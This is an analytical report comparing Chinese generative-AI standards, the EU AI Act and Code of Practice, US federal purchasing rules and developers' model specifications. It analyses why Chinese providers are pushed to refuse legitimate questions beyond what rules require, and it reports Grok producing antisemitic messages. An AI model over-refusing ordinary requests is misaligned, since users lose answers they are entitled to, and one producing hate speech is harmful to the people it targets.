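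If a company samples 300 legitimate questions, a model can refuse at most 15 of them (5%) and still pass. With a sample this small, chance can decide the result. If the sample comes from a very large set of questions, a model that would refuse exactly 5% of the whole set fails about 43% of the time, and one that would refuse 7% passes about 10% of the time. A cautious company would therefore aim for a refusal rate well below 5%.

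The 5% ceiling also applies to all the topics together. Suppose the company has 500 questions that the model should answer, of which 20 are about Chinese history. A random sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them. If the model refused all 12 and answered everything else, its refusal rate would be 4% and it would pass. A regulator who looked at the results by topic would notice this, but the pass mark doesn't require that check.

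The tests of the model's answers apply to what comes "directly" out of the model, before any other processing. A company therefore can't pass by putting a strict filter around an unrestricted model. It has to change the model's own behavior, probably through post-training or the choice of training data, though the definition doesn't rule out a system prompt. This may help explain why some restrictions remain in open-weight models that people run abroad.

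### What the 2025 standard changed

The 2025 standard kept the same risks and pass marks but changed their status. In TC260-003, the list of risks was "normative", meaning part of the requirements, and the pass marks for refusals were also requirements. The 2025 standard puts both in appendices marked "for Reference". Its main text still contains the 90% mark for acceptable answers and refers to the 31 risks, so this change probably makes less difference than one would expect from the label.

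The 2024 document required three samples of 1,000 answers each, one checked by hand, one with keywords and one with a classifier. The 2025 version merges the last two. It also requires the question banks to cover every language the service supports. This could well affect people who use the service in English, since a company that tested its model only in Chinese could have missed quite different behavior in English.

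The 2025 standard drops several strict rules that were in TC260-003. One required a company that built its service on another company's foundation model (a large general model that others adapt) to choose one already filed with the authorities. Bit Wise reports that some people read this as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama 3, while some Chinese lawyers thought a company could still use one after enough further training. Another rule banned training with information that China blocks online. Companies must still filter illegal content out of their data, but not everything the authorities block is necessarily illegal in itself.

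The 2024 rules also told companies to act, for example by suspending the service, when a user entered prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard replaces these numbers with "many times" and "a certain number of times", and requires companies to publish their own limits. It also leaves out a paragraph urging developers to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself.

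The standard became more specific about services that run on a phone or other device. These services must check generated content with tools such as keyword lists and update those lists when the device goes online. Such filters work even when the conversation never reaches the company's servers.

### Filing with the regulator

Regulators also test the model themselves. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through filing in 2024. A company submits its self-assessment, user agreement, rules for labeling training data, blocked keywords and test questions. It also gives provincial regulators accounts to test the model before launch. If the regulators don't like the answers, the company retrains the model and resubmits it, sometimes repeatedly.

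Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a license. Angela Huyue Zhang, citing lawyers, describes it as a registration that many companies complete with local regulators. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators treat it as a license, since they withhold acceptance until a model satisfies them. The lawyers' accounts fit Sheehan's description better, at least for public chatbots. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, but the company still can't launch until the regulator is satisfied.

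The regulator may also expect higher scores than the published standard requires. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, says provincial offices often do. It advises clients to show that their models refuse at least 97% of the questions they should refuse, instead of the required 95%. On a 300-question test, that allows nine wrong answers instead of 15. NetEase also recommends a bank of 5,000 to 10,000 test questions, although the standard requires only 2,000.

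Filing has not stopped companies from launching many services. About 190 models had completed it by August 2024. The total reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice of filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), puts it at 1,245 by 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications, which call a filed model instead of running their own, had completed a simpler local registration.

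These figures don't show how strict the process is, because the regulator publishes successes but not failures or delays. They also don't show how much each company changed its model to pass. To measure that, an outsider would need the model's answers from before the first round of official testing and after the last, and companies have no reason to publish those. The notice requires live services to display the name and filing number of the model they use, so a researcher can at least match an app to a model.

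### Why a company may block too much

The Interim Measures give companies good reason to err toward refusing. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content, even though a user's question prompted it. The provider must remove illegal content, retrain the model and report the matter to the authorities. Article 21 allows warnings, public criticism, orders to correct the problem and, in serious cases, suspension of the service. Criminal prosecution is also possible. The measures set no specific penalty for refusing a legitimate question.

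The company does better by refusing a question whenever *pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*, where *p* is the probability that the answer would contain prohibited content, *L* is the company's loss from letting such content through, and *c* is its loss from refusing a harmless question. This is the same as *p* > *c*/(*c* + *L*). If *L* is 1,000 times *c*, the company should refuse whenever *p* exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. It would then refuse a question about a historical protest even if it was 99.8% sure that the answer would be legal.

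Vague categories make this worse, because the company can rarely be 99.9% sure that a regulator will not find an answer harmful to the national image. Personal risks to managers also make it worse. Under TC260-003, at least three responsible managers, including the company's legal representative, had to sign an assessment done in-house, although one person could sign in two roles.

The 5% ceiling on refusing legitimate questions, by contrast, discourages companies from refusing too often. TC260 was evidently aware of this problem, because both versions require companies to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and to answer all others. Companies also compete for users, who may leave a chatbot that keeps changing the subject.

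But the ceiling is a weak protection. The company writes the test questions itself, so it can leave out those its model is likely to refuse. The ceiling also seems to apply to the model and not to the filter around it, since the 2025 standard lists the duty to answer legitimate questions under "Model Output Safety". If so, a company's model could refuse 3% of legitimate questions in the test, and its filter could block many more once the service is running.

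Refusals measured in Chinese models can be hard to interpret. If a chatbot refuses a question about Tibet, the rules may have required the refusal, or the company may have been more cautious than the rules required. The rules constrained the model in both cases, but only a required refusal shows what the government asked for.

### From seven principles to the AI Act

The EU started from broader values than China did, and its rules are much less specific about what models should answer. The seven principles its expert group published in 2019 include "human agency and oversight" and "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". Recital 27 of the AI Act calls for developers to apply these principles in the design and use of models "when possible", which leaves developers plenty of discretion.

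The binding articles treat AI systems and models differently. A system is a product for some use, such as software that ranks job applicants. Systems in sensitive areas, including employment, education, credit and law enforcement, count as high-risk. Several of the principles, including human oversight, became fairly concrete duties for providers of these systems. Fairness became, in part, a duty to look for, prevent and correct biases that could harm people's rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

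Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. All developers of these models must document them, and developers of the most powerful ones must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. A chatbot in ordinary conversation is usually not a high-risk system, so the detailed duties on oversight and bias don't apply to it.

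The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. CSET describes it as a voluntary tool, but the European Commission expects developers that don't sign it to explain how else they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, "and not AI systems". A model normally falls into that group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

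The values changed again at this stage. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the final Code names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and the manipulation of human behavior and opinion. "Human agency and oversight" is reflected in the risk of losing control. "Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness" has no direct counterpart, although early drafts had included the infringement of fundamental rights. Under the final Code, developers should still consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other risks, but this leaves much more to their judgment.

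### What Measure 7.1 requires

Before selling a model with systemic risk in Europe, a company that has signed the Code sends a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under Measure 7.1, the report must describe how the company intends the model to behave. In practice, this is a model specification. It has four parts, according to Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a brief for the research organization GovAI:

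- the principles the model should follow
- how the model should prioritize different principles and instructions when they conflict
- the topics on which it should refuse
- the system prompt

The Code doesn't specify how detailed the principles must be. A company could write that its model should not help people obtain chemical weapons, but not say whether the model may explain how nerve agents affect the body. Chan argues that the company should include any detail that could significantly change the risks, because the AI Office uses the specification to judge whether the company's safeguards fit those risks.

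Chan applies the same reasoning to conflicts between principles. OpenAI's specification contains more than 30 principles, and 30 principles make 435 pairs. (Chan gives more than 800, apparently counting each pair twice.) Nobody can usefully describe what the model should do in every case, so Chan thinks companies need to cover only the conflicts that matter for serious risks, such as the one between honesty and withholding dangerous information.

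It is also unclear which system prompt a company has to submit when it uses the same model with different prompts in its app and in the interface it sells to other developers. Chan found that xAI's Grok 4 had an instruction about nonpartisan answers in its chat prompt but not in its prompt for the developer interface. If xAI submitted only one of these prompts, the AI Office could be misled about how the model behaves elsewhere. Chan therefore argues that companies must submit the prompts for all their own products that use the model. This interpretation is sensible, but it is one researcher's and doesn't bind the AI Office.

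Measure 7.1 leaves the model's behavior largely to the developer. One company could tell its model never to compare political candidates, while another could tell its model to compare them and pick one. Both could describe their choice in full and satisfy the measure. The second company might have to explain why its model doesn't manipulate voters, but the Code doesn't prescribe the model's answer.

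The duty to reduce risks does limit some answers. A developer whose model gave anyone working instructions for a biological weapon would struggle to argue that its safeguards were adequate. The EU rules could therefore change what a model says or refuses in the four areas that the Code names, but they probably wouldn't change its answers to most questions about politics, religion or history.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

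In July 2026 the EU changed the AI Act's timetable and added two bans. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the delay of the high-risk rules mainly to late technical standards and late national arrangements for checking compliance. The National Law Review notes that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

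| Obligation | Original date | Current date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI for sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images | None | 2 December 2026 |
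| High-risk systems in areas such as employment and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to a model or order its recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers therefore had a year, from August 2025, in which the duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them. Studies of these rules' effects should treat August 2025 and August 2026 as separate dates, because a company might have complied on either date or well before both.

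AI generators already on the market before August 2026 also had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as AI-generated, according to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply much later, so a company selling software to rank job applicants has no duty under them to check it for bias until December 2027. The amendments make such checks easier, but don't require them, by allowing many more developers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

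### Did the principles shrink on the way?

Critics of the AI Act argue that its values lost much of their meaning once lawyers and engineers made them workable. Moats's *The Narrowing of Values* gives the example of transparency, taken from the scholars Busuioc, Curtin and Almada. Transparency used to mean that a company opened its records and accounts to outsiders, but in the debate about machine learning it came to mean explaining how an algorithm reaches a decision. A company can explain its algorithm well and still hide who decided to use it and why.

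Moats and Sonja Trifuljesko saw something similar at a Finnish AI ethics start-up, which helped Helsinki and Amsterdam build public registers of the cities' AI systems. The start-up began with a set of principles and settled on transparency, which it expected to make the others achievable. By the end, transparency mainly meant that developers reported information about their own systems. The start-up needed developers, officials and the public to take part, and each group influenced what the principle could mean, so its meaning could change without anyone acting in bad faith.

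Measure 7.1 fits this account fairly well. Transparency about a model's values has become a document that the developer writes about itself and sends to a regulator, and the measure gives ordinary users no right to read it.

Moats replies to the critics that some narrowing is inevitable, because nobody can take every action that a principle might suggest. He proposes asking instead how reversible the narrowing is, and in particular whether the people in charge respond when outsiders complain. The Chinese rules support his claim that some narrowing is inevitable, since a regulator can count refusals but can't grade an answer for friendship.

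The 2026 amendments give mixed evidence on reversibility. Lawmakers responded to the spread of apps that undress people in photographs by banning them, which widened the law's protections. But they also weakened the duty on AI literacy. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to "take measures to support" that understanding.

I find the reply only partly convincing for the Code, because the drafters could have kept fairness and still had workable rules. Testing whether a model rates a job application differently when only the name changes is much easier than testing whether humans might lose control of the model. The drafters may have had good reasons to concentrate on catastrophes, but ease of testing can't have been the main one.

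### Whether a tester could tell pass from fail

A tester with access only to a chatbot could check it against the Chinese standard by asking 300 questions it should refuse and 300 it should answer, then comparing the refusal rates with the standard's 95% and 5% thresholds. If the chatbot refused 60 of the legitimate questions, or 20%, the tester would have good reason to think something was wrong.

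She still couldn't declare that the company had failed, because the company uses its own questions, which are generally not public, and the regulator uses others. She would also be testing the model and the filter together. If the model is open-weight, she can download it and test it without the filter, but that version may differ from the one the company filed.

Grading the answers is harder than counting refusals. "Harming the national image" has no precise boundary, so one grader might object to 80 answers out of 1,000 and pass the model, while another might object to 130 and fail it. The pass mark is an exact number, but the result depends on what each grader counts as harmful.

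The same tester could learn very little about compliance with the EU's general-purpose model rules, though she could learn a good deal about the model. If the chatbot favored one political party, she would need the specification to know whether the developer intended this. Even if the answers contradicted the specification, that alone wouldn't prove the specification false, because the developer might have described its intentions honestly but trained the model badly. The AI Office could still ask for an explanation or better safeguards.

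The new ban on intimate images comes closest to a test of outputs. It covers systems designed to produce such images, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which producing them is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A tester who repeatedly obtained realistic nude pictures of a real person who had not consented would have strong evidence of such an outcome. To show that the safeguards were inadequate, an investigator would have to compare the developer's measures, such as refusal training and filters, with the best available. A developer with good safeguards could therefore comply even if someone occasionally got around them, provided it responded properly once it knew.

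## Purchasing rules in the United States since 2025

The US government has tried to influence what models say through its purchasing rather than through regulation. Under Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow the two Unbiased AI Principles. Agencies have since turned the principles into contract terms, which differ rather a lot between agencies. The terms let an agency demand documents, run tests and end a contract, but they mostly do not specify what result would count as a failure.

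### What the order asks of a model

The first principle, truth-seeking, is that a model "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and should also indicate when the evidence is limited or conflicting.

Under the second principle, ideological neutrality, a model may not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas", and the order gives DEI as its example. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. At the signing, Trump said Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025).

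The word "intentionally" makes the neutrality principle hard to enforce. A model can pick up a slant from its training text without the developer wanting it, so an agency could measure the slant and still not know whether it was deliberate. The truth-seeking principle does not depend on intent, so an agency could reject a model for false answers without asking why it gives them.

### The December 2025 memo

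The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and management. Its director supplied them on 11 December 2025 in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo repeats both principles but leaves out the reference to DEI. From the day it was issued, every new federal request to buy a language model had to include contract terms on compliance with the principles. Agencies should add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them.

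An agency must ask every vendor for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may do with the product
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes the training, the known risks and the test results
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to send feedback about outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough

A vendor could supply all four without testing its model for political bias. The acceptable use policy restricts the customer, not the model. Developers commonly write model cards for all their customers, so most vendors probably had much of this material ready before the memo appeared.

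An agency that wants more assurance can request the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. The memo's example of such a test is a pair of prompts that differ only in their political side, such as requests for a speech for a Republican and the same speech for a Democrat. The agency can also ask about any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's rules. These answers would be very useful for studying whether declarations constrain models, because a vendor might have to list what it altered for China or the European Union. But the answers go to the agency, and the memo does not require anyone to publish them.

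How much an agency asks for depends on how it plans to use the model. Vought notes that neutrality will probably matter less than truth-seeking for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, and that public chatbots may need more documentation.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures and give their staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The memo does not assign an official to read a model's answers regularly, and it sets no pass mark. If an agency's staff use a model mainly to draft emails and summarize meetings, a political slant could easily go unreported for years.

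Under the memo, agencies should make these requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor "refuses to take corrective action" after the agency identifies a breach. A vendor that fixes the problem when asked should therefore be fairly safe from termination. The memo does not apply to national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable. It expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

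### The Energy Department's clause

The Department of Energy sent its contracting officers a ready-made clause on 8 May 2026, almost two months after the deadline. The department's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) keeps both principles but rewords them. Truth-seeking becomes an orientation toward "factual, grounded, and accurate outputs with documented limitations". Neutrality means that the model's answers do not "systematically favor or disfavor" any party or school of thought, unless a user asks for a particular perspective. The clause separately bars intentional partisan framing, but its definition of neutrality does not depend on intention, so it is easier to test than the order's wording.

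The contractor must run documented evaluations for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, using question sets that the government defines or approves and including prompt pairs "where feasible". It must re-verify the model's compliance at least once a year, unless the department sets another schedule. The department sees a summary of the results if it asks for one.

The clause sets no limit on the difference between the two sides. Suppose a contractor runs 200 prompt pairs, and the model refuses only the Republican request in 12 of them and only the Democratic request in 8. An even-handed model would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. If the contractor ran 2,000 pairs and the counts were 120 and 80, chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time. The same model could therefore look "systematically" biased or not depending on the number of pairs, which the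 clause also leaves open.

The letter directs officials to set minimum accuracy and performance thresholds in individual purchases, so a contract could include a numerical threshold. The department's chief AI officer must approve the purchase in writing before the award if the system affects matters such as people's rights or safety. Neither the letter nor the clause assigns anyone to read the system's answers afterward.

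If the department decides that a contractor has materially failed to comply, it sends a written notice and sets a deadline for correcting the problem. After that it can withhold payment, suspend some of the model's functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or terminate the contract. This range of penalties is easier to use than termination alone, because an agency that depends on a chatbot may hesitate to lose it but could well withhold a payment.

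The clause does not cover management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run the national laboratories. The department says this is because the policy is difficult to apply to research, and it has promised further guidance.

### The General Services Administration's three versions

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies use to buy goods and services, so its wording can affect purchases across the government. In March 2026, it published the first draft of clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The draft copied both of the order's principles almost word for word and gave "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as its example of an ideological dogma. It left out the order's exception for judgments that the user requests or can easily see, so, read literally, it would not have let a vendor excuse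 a built-in political judgment by disclosing it.

Contractors had to make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles. The government could test the deployed system at any time with its own automated benchmarks, and did not have to reveal the questions or the method. It could suspend the system until the contractor solved the problem. If the contract ended because of a breach of the principles, the government could charge the contractor the cost of removing the system.

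GSA published a second draft on 17 June. It gave way to industry on many points, for example by dropping a license to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose". The neutrality terms were the one area where the June draft was stricter, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), a client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block. Contractors now had to "ensure" compliance, not just make commercial efforts toward it.

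The June draft replaced the mention of DEI with a list of ways a contractor might embed an ideological judgment. The list, as quoted by Venable (2026), includes "training data selection," fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), system prompts and the documents a model looks up before answering. These cover most of the ways a company can shape a model's behavior. GSA would still keep its benchmarks secret unless it took action against a contractor for bias. The draft softened the penalties somewhat. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a cap on removal costs and a requirement to give the contractor written notice and a chance to fix the breach before ending the contract for cause.

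More than 75 comments arrived by August. Many companies that sell AI to the government did not build the model they sell, and they objected to being held responsible for any political bias in it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wrote that such contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

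BSA, a software industry group, proposed limiting the duty to commercially reasonable efforts and replacing the government's secret tests with widely available ones. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a civil liberties group, and three other organizations urged GSA to remove the "ill-defined" neutrality requirements altogether.

Palantir's objection is reasonable about training, because a reseller can't retrain a model it doesn't own and may not know what text the developer trained it on. But a reseller can test the model, write a system prompt and switch suppliers.

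GSA issued the final text at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that the term "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments. The remaining text is close to the truth-seeking principle. The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to build a model that puts "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. A contractor that had worked seriously on accuracy could probably satisfy this duty even if its model leaned to one side.

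GSA weakened the contractor's written duty but kept the government's power to test models and widened its power to suspend them. The government may still run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". It may now suspend a model "at any time", whereas the June draft tied suspension to performance problems. On request, contractors must still provide documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles", although the clause no longer lists those principles.

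A vendor that can't see the test may try to guess what the testers dislike. Suppose an official asks for unemployment figures by race, and the model adds a paragraph on hiring discrimination. Testers might disagree about whether that is useful context or unsolicited ideology. The vendor's safest course would be to train the model to leave the paragraph out, even if nobody at GSA would have objected. Chinese companies have a similar reason to refuse more than their rules require, though they risk much heavier penalties.

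Most people who commented on the final clause were relieved. "Hallelujah," Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). She thinks the changes show "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that the new wording leaves less room for political misuse, but that an official could still read it broadly enough to pressure a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation agreed that the government should test models for bias, but objected that nobody knows what "unsolicited ideological content" means.

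Contractors have seven days to tell the government about a material change that materially increases a model's bias. They have 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The clause is provisional in a sense, because GSA issued it as a departure from its existing regulations and a formal rulemaking will follow.

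Despite GSA's retreat, the order and the OMB memo still require contract terms on both principles. An agency that buys a model through GSA may therefore have to add its own neutrality terms.

### The Pentagon's templates

The Pentagon issued its guidance on 20 October 2026, more than seven months after OMB's deadline. In a memo to the military's purchasing chiefs, John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, wrote that compliance with the White House's directions is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The memo includes three templates. Officials who need a model use one to choose which documents to require from vendors. Another has standard language telling bidders what to submit, and the third has wording for the contract.

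The templates keep both principles, and their stated purpose is to help staff "document, solicit, and enforce" them. Each part of the military can adapt the language to its own purchase and level of risk. Harper's account mentions no test, no threshold and nobody who would check a model's answers. The Pentagon judges compliance from information the contractor supplies, and it expects less from resellers. Many military systems are also national security systems, to which the OMB memo does not apply.

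Other departments have issued instructions too. HUD, the federal housing department, announced one that carries out the same order and memo.

| Document | What it keeps of the principles | Test | Who checks the answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OMB memo, December 2025 | Both, without the mention of DEI | Agency may ask for the vendor's own bias tests | Staff may report bad outputs |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Both, naming DEI | Government's secret benchmarks, if it chooses to run them | Government, by automated test |
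| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | Both, reworded | Question sets the government defines or approves, with yearly re-verification | Contractor |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | Both, without the mention of DEI | Government benchmarks, revealed only if it acts against a contractor for bias | Government, by automated test |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | Mainly truth-seeking | Government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors | Government, by automated test |
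| Pentagon templates, October 2026 | Both | None mentioned by Harper | Nobody mentioned by Harper |

American vendors have no equivalent of China's pass marks. A vendor could score well on one agency's prompt pairs and still lose a sale at another because officials there dislike an answer they happened to see.

### No known case of enforcement

As of 6 December 2026, no agency is publicly known to have refused, altered or ended a contract because a model breached the principles. This is based on a general search of rules, legal commentary and news, not a dedicated search for terminated contracts, so it may have missed a case that drew little attention. The administration's dispute with Anthropic, which Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls a "very public breakup", was about how the government could use the company's models, not about their neutrality.

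The lack of cases is weak evidence that the rules have no effect. GSA's final clause had been in force for only seven weeks by then, and the Pentagon's templates for about as long. Agencies are supposed to let a vendor correct a breach before they terminate a contract, and they could handle this by email, leaving no public record. Vendors may also have adjusted their models in advance to avoid a breach. There would be no terminations whether every model complied or no agency ever checked.

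It would help to know how many outputs federal staff have reported as violations and how vendors responded. The memo requires agencies to have a process for such reports but does not require them to publish the reports. Researchers could also compare the version of a chatbot that a company sells to the government with the one it sells to everyone else. If only the government version became more neutral after the terms took effect, the contract would be a likely cause. A company that changed all its versions at once might have been responding to the order, its customers or critics in the press.

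### Federal purchases of Grok

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, which gave the government an early reason to apply its principles. Musk blamed manipulation, according to a BBC report cited in a letter from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026). Trump signed the order later that month. Decrypt reported that xAI also won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July.

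On 28 August, a coalition led by Public Citizen asked OMB to block Grok from federal use. Public Citizen (2025) cited Grok's "ideological bias, erratic behavior, and tolerance for hate speech" and called it incompatible with the administration's principles. The coalition was using an order against "woke" AI to oppose a chatbot whose owner had often complained about "woke" AI. Axios (2025) counted more than 30 groups behind the letter and noted that most of them object to many of Trump's policies.

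GSA then signed an agreement that made Grok available to every federal agency. In a second letter that October, Public Citizen (2025) wrote that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had acknowledged in testimony that Grok's reported behavior contradicted the order. Even if the critics' description of his testimony is accurate, an acknowledgment that some reported answers would violate a principle is not a finding that a vendor has breached a contract.

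Some of the critics' arguments rely on safety rules instead of the two principles. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen argued, in a statement carried by Common Dreams, that OMB's guidance requires agencies to stop using unsafe and untrustworthy AI. An essay in Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, argued that a system without "robust, publicly verifiable safety testing" does not meet the government's purchasing standards.

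The government said little publicly in response. Public Citizen told Decrypt that OMB had not replied to either of its 2025 letters. Lawfare published a similar criticism, that agencies had carried on with "limited public explanation or visible reassessment". GSA's agreement records the government's decision without giving the reasons for it.

A government lawyer could still have defended the purchase. The worst outputs came before the order, and the contract terms implementing it did not exist until December. If users had provoked the answers, as Musk suggested, the exception for user-prompted judgments might have applied. Under the later memo, xAI could also have kept its contract by correcting the problem.

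But while these arguments explain why xAI may not have been in breach, they don't explain why GSA chose to offer Grok to every agency weeks after the complaint. The truth-seeking principle has no exception for answers that a user provokes, and an agency can decline to buy a product without proving a breach. The episode suggests that the declaration alone had little influence on this purchase, but it is much weaker evidence about the contract terms, which came later.

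Agencies have had better tools since then, if they use them. The difference Chan found between Grok 4's system prompts means that an agency connecting through the developer interface could get less neutral answers than a member of the public using the app. The OMB memo lets the agency ask to see the prompt, but system prompts are among the optional documents, so the agency may never learn of the difference.

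## What developers' published model specifications take from national values

Few developers publish a specification, and those that do rarely name a government's declaration as the source of a rule. The rules often resemble declared values such as fairness and human control, but that doesn't show where they came from. In 2023 Anthropic took some principles from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments adopted but which isn't about AI. OpenAI lets local law override its rules in national versions of ChatGPT, but doesn't let local values alone do so.

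### Who publishes a specification

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no detailed specification for models from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai (Zhipu) or Alibaba. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* counts only OpenAI and Anthropic as having published one, which also excludes Mistral. Google DeepMind once wrote rules for a chatbot called Sparrow, but Chan says it is unclear whether they still apply to the company's models.

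Outsiders can't read what DeepSeek or Alibaba tells its own trainers about the core socialist values, which leaves a large gap in the evidence on China. In Europe, the AI Office receives specifications under Measure 7.1, but the public may never see them.

### Where the published values come from

OpenAI published the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the text with the old Spec and found no change in the "red-line principles", a set of commitments. The main ones apply wherever OpenAI's models are used.

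In its red lines, OpenAI (2025) calls human safety and human rights "paramount". It rules out the use of its models for persecution, mass surveillance or "eroding participation in civic processes", and wants humanity to stay in control of AI. Most of this resembles UNESCO's recommendation, but the red lines don't mention any treaty, law or declaration, so readers can't tell from them whether anyone at OpenAI had read UNESCO's text.

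OpenAI names scientific objectivity and deliberative discourse as influences on its approach to political neutrality, neither of which is a government text. Under the October 2025 version of its model specification, a model asked about legalizing euthanasia should normally explain the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a side. It should still state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

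The sources of Anthropic's 2023 constitution are much clearer. According to the Future of Life Institute, its 58 principles drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service, the Sparrow rules, non-Western perspectives and Anthropic's own research. One principle favored the response that most encourages "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", which closely follows the declaration's first article. Anthropic used the principles directly in training. A model criticized and rewrote its own answers using the principles, then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that fitted the principles better. Anthropic then trained the model on the results.

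A reader can therefore trace this value by name from a 1948 text to a training method. Tracing it to the model's answers is harder, because Anthropic also used other methods, including human ratings, and outsiders don't know how much each contributed.

The link to national values seems weaker in the constitution Anthropic released in January 2026. In *Examining Constitutional AI*, Skeadas, Levine and colleagues urge the company to cite the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and other human rights law. They object that words such as "ethical" and "caring" can justify very different behavior. Mowshowitz describes the document as concerned with character and virtue, whereas OpenAI mostly writes rules of action. Virtues are even harder than rules to match with a government's text.

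### Rules for the model and rules for the customer

OpenAI gives each rule in the Spec a level of authority, which determines who can change it. A government agency that builds a service on OpenAI's models counts as a developer, like any business customer. ChatGPT is OpenAI's own product, so national versions of it have separate limits. The table shows how both sets of limits apply to some rules from the October 2025 version. Mowshowitz found this hierarchy of authority fundamentally unchanged in the new Spec.

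| Rule | Level | Can an agency building its own service change it? | Can a national version of ChatGPT change it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Don't help manipulate the political views of particular people or groups | Root | No | Only to comply with the law |
| Don't discriminate by protected traits | Root | No | Only to comply with the law |
| Don't produce erotica or gore outside suitable contexts | System | No | Only to comply with the law |
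| Take an objective point of view | User | Yes, by explicit instruction | Only to comply with the law |
| Tone and style | Guideline | Yes | Yes |

A finance ministry could tell the model to argue for a tax increase, because objectivity is a default that developers can change, but it couldn't have the model tailor the argument to pensioners' fears.

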